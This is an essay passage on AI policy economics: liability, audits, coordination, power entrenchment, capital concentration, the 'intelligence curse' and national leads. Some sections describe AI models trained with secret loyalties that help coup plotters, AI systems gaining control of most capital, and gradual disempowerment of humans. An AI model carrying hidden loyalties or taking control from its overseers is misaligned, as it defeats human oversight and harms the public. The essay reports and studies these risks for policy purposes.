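Liability could reverse the decision. If the developer had to pay for the whole accident, skipping the work would cost it $2 billion on average, and it would choose to wait. If victims could prove fault only half the time, the expected cost would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would hurry. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. This would give them a reason to be careful, but not to slow down if they can be careful quickly. Limited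 liability also weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

An audit affects a company's behavior only if failing it has consequences. Suppose auditors have a 50% chance of noticing that a developer skipped six weeks of work. If they can only make it do the work then, skipping delays the developer by three weeks on average instead of six. A failed audit would have to delay the release by about 12 weeks to remove the incentive to skip. Mowshowitz similarly worries that an unwilling company could easily game the risk reports in Amodei's proposal. He says Anthropic itself has written one safety document to satisfy a California law and another that it follows in practice.

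A licence to coordinate would let companies delay together, and each would then lose only $0.05 billion by waiting. But a company that secretly broke the agreement could still gain about $1.4 billion, so the licence needs fast inspection to be useful. If evaluators exposed the breach within a week and rivals immediately resumed work, the company's head start would be worth only about $0.2 billion.

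A binding rule can add a penalty, but if a regulator had a one-in-four chance of catching the developer, the fine would have to exceed about $5.6 billion to outweigh the gain. California's SB 53, the law that Mowshowitz mentions, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The power to block a model would be a much stronger deterrent, and it would also apply to companies that never wanted to cooperate.

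An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind American ones. One shared delay of six weeks would leave most of that gap, but six such delays would let Chinese companies gain more than eight months if they kept their pace. They would gain less if they rely mainly on distilling American models.

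## Whether corporate development entrenches existing power

A delay that lets Chinese developers catch up changes who holds power as well as how fast AI improves. Some critics of corporate AI care mostly about power and expect large companies to entrench themselves whether research speeds up or slows down. The market for AI models shows little sign of this so far. But most of the critics' arguments concern AI that can do nearly all paid work, which nobody has built yet.

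### What counts as entrenchment

A development entrenches those who hold wealth or power if it makes them harder to displace for a long time. One rough measure is the chance that a leader loses its place in a given year. A company with a 20% chance of losing its lead each year can expect to keep it for about five years. If a new technology cuts that chance to 2%, the company can expect to lead for about 50 years. It is then much more entrenched, even if its market share stays at 60%.

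Entrenchment is different from inequality, because a very unequal society can have different rich people in every generation. A temporary lead isn't entrenchment either, since the company with the best AI model in March may lose first place by June. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum post by Rudolf Laine, similarly distinguishes inequality from its main concern, that AI could make existing powers harder to displace and leave everyone else unable to change society.

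The argument that corporate AI will cause entrenchment has four premises.

1. AI comes to do most paid work.
2. A small group of companies and investors owns that AI.
3. Owning it lets them protect their position in ways that owners of earlier machines couldn't.
4. Taxes, elections and competitors fail to dislodge them.

If research stalls well short of AGI, the first premise is false and most of the argument fails. A weaker version would survive, because an established software company can keep its customers for years without inventing much.

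### When machines earn most of the income

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) defend a revised version of the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate. Rich people save more of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings, so their share of wealth should keep growing. Trammell and Patel think this process used to limit itself. For example, a delivery company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van, so investors who keep buying vans earn less on each one and pay drivers more.

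The strength of this limit depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital per worker grows tenfold while technology stays the same, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by a factor of

10^((σ − 1)/σ).

Whether capital's share of income grows as capital accumulates depends on how easily it can replace labor, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital per worker grows tenfold, a capital share that starts at 30% falls to 4% when σ is 0.5 but rises to 58% when σ is 2. Most estimates put σ well below one, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*. Trammell and Patel agree that this was true in the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, but argue that AI and robots will eventually push σ above one. For example, self-driving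 vans don't need drivers, so investors can keep adding them without bidding up wages.

Economists have long worried about this. Krugman recounts that David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821 and conceded that it often harms workers. British wages eventually rose a great deal, because the new machines still needed people to run them.

If machines earned most of the income, it would go to their owners. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half hold 1%. About half of the poorest half's wealth is in property, typically their own inexpensive homes, which can't be used to make robots.

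Differences in saving would then compound. If rich households earn 10% a year on their wealth and save 80% of that income, while others earn 6% and save 40%, the first group's wealth grows by 8% a year and the second's by 2.4%. The ratio between them becomes about five times as large in 30 years. If automation made both returns ten times as high, this would take a little over four years.

So far this is only inequality. It becomes entrenchment if the same families stay rich, which depends on how often fortunes disappear. *Uneven Growth* (2022), by Benjamin Moll and colleagues, includes this in a model of automation. In the long run,

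r − ρ = p × γ × α,

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, p is the yearly chance that a household's fortune is lost, γ is the curvature of utility, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. With p at 4% and γ at 2, the return exceeds ρ by 2.4 percentage points when capital gets 30% of income, and by 7.2 points when it gets 90%. Automation therefore makes fortunes grow faster while they last. But at the same p, the average fortune still lasts only 25 years.

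Trammell and Patel expect p to fall as well. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending what they inherit, and AI might make such restrictions much harder to escape. Founding a successful company, the main way for a poorer person to overtake a rich one, would stop working once AI founded the companies. If p fell to 1%, the average fortune would last a century. Poor countries would face the same problem as poor people, since they have usually caught up by putting cheap labour to better use.

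The most important objection is that some work may stay human. Someone might spend $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on personal care, and always want them in the same proportion. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 90% and nobody can automate the care, care makes up 91% of the new bill. Most income would then go to human carers, even though machines had become far more productive. Trammell and Patel accept this reasoning but don't expect important work to stay human forever. Their argument only requires that customers find the machine version an adequate substitute.

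A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote a paper on gradual loss of human control, objects that today's investors might not keep their position either. AI systems would understand new kinds of investment much better than the people who nominally owned them, so the AIs could end up controlling most capital.

### States that no longer need workers

Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens. For example, a government might spend $150,000 on a child's education and collect an extra $300,000 in taxes over that person's career. If AI reduced the extra tax to $30,000, the government would lose $120,000 on each child. It would then pay for schools only if it valued education for other reasons or feared the voters.

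Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that many governments would stop paying. They compare AI with oil in countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and have little need for a productive population. They respond to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that wanting teachers isn't enough to fund them if parents have lost their wages and the state gets its money from AI companies.

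The evidence Drago and Laine cite is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences largely to how threatened the rulers feel. Rulers who fear their people may spend generously on them even without needing their labour.

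Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a shift towards Norway's or Saudi Arabia's levels as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, is a democracy with excellent public services. This suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter at least as much as its source.

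*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds a reason those institutions might weaken. Companies and governments that let AI make decisions can act faster than ones that wait for people, so competition pushes all of them to hand more control to AI. No single step looks like a seizure of power, and even the people in charge at the start may lose control.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy, arguing that people can have power because they can cause damage, not only because the economy needs them. The commenter on their essay is unconvinced. He expects states to rely on machines that a virus can't hurt, and to get better at detecting rebels before they act. A state that feared its citizens' ability to do harm would also have a reason to control them more tightly.

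*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) questions whether these gradual scenarios are consistent, because they assume that AI keeps progressing while political and economic systems break down. Companies need functioning courts, power grids and capital markets to build data centres. A serious collapse, though terrible, could therefore stop AI development before people had lost all their influence.

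### Taking power by force

A coup normally needs many people's help. If 100 officials each decided independently and had a 95% chance of going along with a coup, all of them would agree only 0.6% of the time. A hundred copies of one obedient AI model would behave almost identically, so the chance that all of them cooperated would be close to 95%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three main dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leaders rather than its laws, developers could train secret loyalties into models that other organisations use, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, names the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

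These dangers require AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A developer would also need a large lead, because other organisations with similar systems could defend themselves. Public rankings may not reveal such a lead, because a developer can keep its best model private. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it protected the public from software attacks but also gave a small group exclusive access to a powerful tool.

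Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy critical AI systems from more than one independent supplier. Two suppliers provide little protection if they sell versions of the same model.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2024 that economies of scale could concentrate the AI industry. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it serves, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. It can also use the same model for many products.

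The number of developers that can survive depends on whether sales grow faster than training costs. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on frontier models, developers keep half after the cost of running the models, and each developer needs $10 billion a year for research and training. The market can support three equal companies. If the cost of research and training rises to $50 billion while sales triple, it can support only one. If sales grow tenfold instead, it can support six. Competition would probably reduce margins, so the market would support fewer companies in each case.

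The lead in AI has changed often so far. The top position on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, founded in 2015 and 2021, overtook Google even though Google had invented the transformer and had far more money. Open-weight models usually follow the leaders within months.

The same five companies could take turns leading AI development for years while rising costs kept everyone else out. A new frontier developer would therefore be better evidence against entrenchment than OpenAI and Google trading places again.

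The owners of AI developers change less often than the leading models do. Google still owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, whichever company has the best model. A large investor with stakes in several developers could profit whichever of them succeeds.

### When an early lead becomes permanent

Past technological leads have usually faded. Britain lost its early dominance in machinery, and American companies lost theirs in semiconductors, according to a post accompanying *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND. The study examines what would have to be different about AGI for a lead to grow instead.

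Sytsma models two groups of countries, one of which gets AGI first. Let x be the gap in the quality of their technology and z the gap in how widely they use it, both measured in logarithms so that zero means equality. If each side has enough hardware, then after the leader's initial head start ends

dx/dt = λₓx + βz
dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

The two λs are negative if followers copy technology and adopt it quickly enough to close the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ here measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The lead fades if

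λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

For example, suppose both λs are −0.2 and the leader starts with gaps of 0.1 in both x and z. If capital adjusts quickly, the leader's income per person starts 22% higher than the follower's. When β and ρ are both 0.1, λₓλ_z is 0.04 and βρ is only 0.01, so copying is the stronger effect and the income difference shrinks to less than 3% in 20 years. When β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ rises to 0.09, above λₓλ_z, and the leader's income is 4.4 times the follower's after 20 years, even though AI never improves itself in this example.

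A shortage of chips slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead if the leader uses its extra income to buy more of them. In this case the lead grows if

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ),

where μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. Keep λₓ at −0.2 and set λ_h to the same value. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to spending 10% of national income on AI hardware, the lead grows whenever β is above 0.2. If μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, almost four times the highest value he considers. The four largest hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of the US economy. On the same rough conversion, β would have to be about 1.5, which is still outside his range.

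Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead grows, but to less than 100 times the follower's income within 20 years | 28% |
| The leader reaches 100 times the follower's income within 20 years | 51% |

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He let λₓ vary from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that a technological lead reinforces itself, as it might if AI did the research. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others, about 5%, produced a gap that large. The result therefore depends mainly on whether AI research speeds itself up within one group faster than the other group can copy it.

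A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead lasted. With fast investment, about 20% of leads faded whether the head start was three months or 24, but the share that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62% with the longer head start.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Moderate measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-improving AI, but only 6% of cases with it. Acting earlier helped in both kinds of case.

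The model describes countries, so it doesn't show whether one company would dominate its own country or who would receive the income. It also assumes that AGI can replace workers completely and does what its operators want. But companies have similar feedback loops, since customers' use of a model helps its developer improve it, and revenue pays for more compute. The lag of open-weight models has been fairly steady, which suggests that copying has limited these loops so far.

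### Fast and slow development

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If models double in ability every eight months, a developer with a four-month lead has a model 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make its model 16 times as capable. With an advantage that large, the developer might be able to win most customers or defeat other countries' cyber defences.

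Past turnover among leading models would then offer little reassurance against entrenchment. The lead could change every few weeks until one company happened to be ahead at the decisive moment and kept it. However, that company might not be one of today's dominant ones. Very fast development could shift power from its current holders to someone else, who would then be hard to remove.

Slow development protects established companies in a different way. A company can shelve a product that would replace its own, as the firm with the older medicine did, and has more time to buy any start-up that threatens it. If frontier models stopped improving, open-weight models would probably match them within a year, and specialist developers would lose most of their advantage. Google would still have its search engine, Microsoft would still have its office software, and both would still have their cloud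 customers. A stall could therefore weaken OpenAI and Anthropic while strengthening the companies that own parts of them.

Slow development also gives challengers time to catch up and legislatures time to pass laws. Whether it favours established companies depends on whether challengers can use the time. Ten extra years helps a start-up that can rent chips and copy published methods, but not one whose only suppliers are its competitors.

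Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without much human labour. One sign would be a fall in the wages paid to build and run each new data centre, including wages at its suppliers.

| Measure | Sign of growing entrenchment | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leader's best private model and its rivals' | It widens as research speeds up | It stays small |
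| Companies at the frontier | No newcomers, even when sales are growing fast | New developers keep arriving |
| Wages as a share of the cost of new AI equipment | They fall towards zero | They stay high because some work still needs people |
| Capital's share of national income | It rises well above 40% as companies adopt AI | It stays between 20% and 40% |

The last measure, capital's share of income, is already a little ambiguous. Trammell and Patel note that it has recently reached 44% in the US business sector outside farming, but that the share for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. The measure that matters most for a sudden seizure of power is the gap between private models, which only the developers and their evaluators can see.

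### Whether slowing rules protect the companies in front

The effect of a waiting period depends on which models have to wait. Say the leading developer reaches a new level of capability in January and its closest rival will get there in May. If every model at that level has to wait 90 days, both companies lose three months and the leader keeps its four-month advantage. If only the most capable model in the world has to wait, the leader restarts in April, and its advantage shrinks to one month. The second rule would help challengers but also reduce the reward for taking the lead.

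Compliance costs probably matter less at the frontier than critics of regulation suggest. A $30 million annual safety audit would take 30% of revenue at a start-up with $100 million in sales, compared with 0.04% at Anthropic. But a company that can pay billions for a training run can also pay for an audit, and lawmakers can exempt smaller companies that aren't training frontier models.

Some evidence suggests that costly rules favour large companies more generally. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% within a week. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

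Fixed limits on quantity are more dangerous. New York capped its number of taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a licence cost about $1 million, because a newcomer could get one only by buying it from an existing owner. A limit on compute that gave each developer a quota based on its past use would protect today's leading developers in the same way. Regulators could avoid much of this effect by auctioning the quotas for short periods or reserving some for new companies.

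A private agreement to slow down would also tend to preserve the existing order, since its members would choose the terms. It could protect them from each other even if it did nothing to keep newcomers out, but any newcomers it didn't bind would gain on them with every month of delay. The proposals that would best restrain the whole industry therefore most need someone outside it to write them.

### Taxes, shares and competition policy

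In the earlier example, rich households' wealth grew by 8% a year and other people's by 2.4%. A tax of about 5% a year on the rich households' wealth would stop the ratio from growing. If returns were ten times as high, the tax would have to be about 31%. Trammell and Patel favour heavy taxes on capital and large inheritances, but they admit that these would slow growth more than such taxes do today, because growth would come mainly from saving and investment.

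Investors could also avoid the tax more easily. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of that investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a return of 5% a year, or about seven months at 100%. To collect much, a country would need most others to cooperate, and any country that refused could grow very rich.

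Wider share ownership would spread the gains without a yearly tax. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for companies to list their shares and for small savers to pool their money, because private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Listing a company late does little to widen ownership. In Anthropic's $81 billion public offering, for example, individuals could buy up to a fifth of the shares on offer, or about 1% of the company.

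A public fund could own a large share of AI companies. If it owned 20% of companies that together made $1 trillion of profit a year, it would receive $200 billion, or about $590 for each American. If profits grew to $10 trillion, each person would get $5,900. But these payments alone would give people an income and little power if a few founders or officials could cancel them. To make power less entrenched, the fund would also need votes in the companies, and the public would need to be able to replace the fund's managers.

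Competition policy deals with corporate control more directly. In 1956 the US government made AT&T's Bell System license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this increased innovation by other companies for many years, but only outside telecommunications. Bell's telecommunications rivals could use its inventions but still couldn't sell much equipment, because Bell controlled the telephone network. Releasing the trained parameters of a leading AI model might similarly do little for developers who couldn't rent enough chips to run it. Requiring cloud companies to sell computing power to competitors on equal terms would help more, as would stopping them from buying promising developers.

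More competitors could also make disaster more likely, as they did in the first example from *Racing to the Precipice*. Trammell and Patel mention the opposite approach, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which countries at the frontier would merge their AI projects into a few very large companies, sell shares to the public, and regulate the companies like utilities. This could reduce the pressure to race and spread the profits widely, but a small group would control nearly all the most capable AI, and the public would depend heavily on the regulator staying independent of that group.
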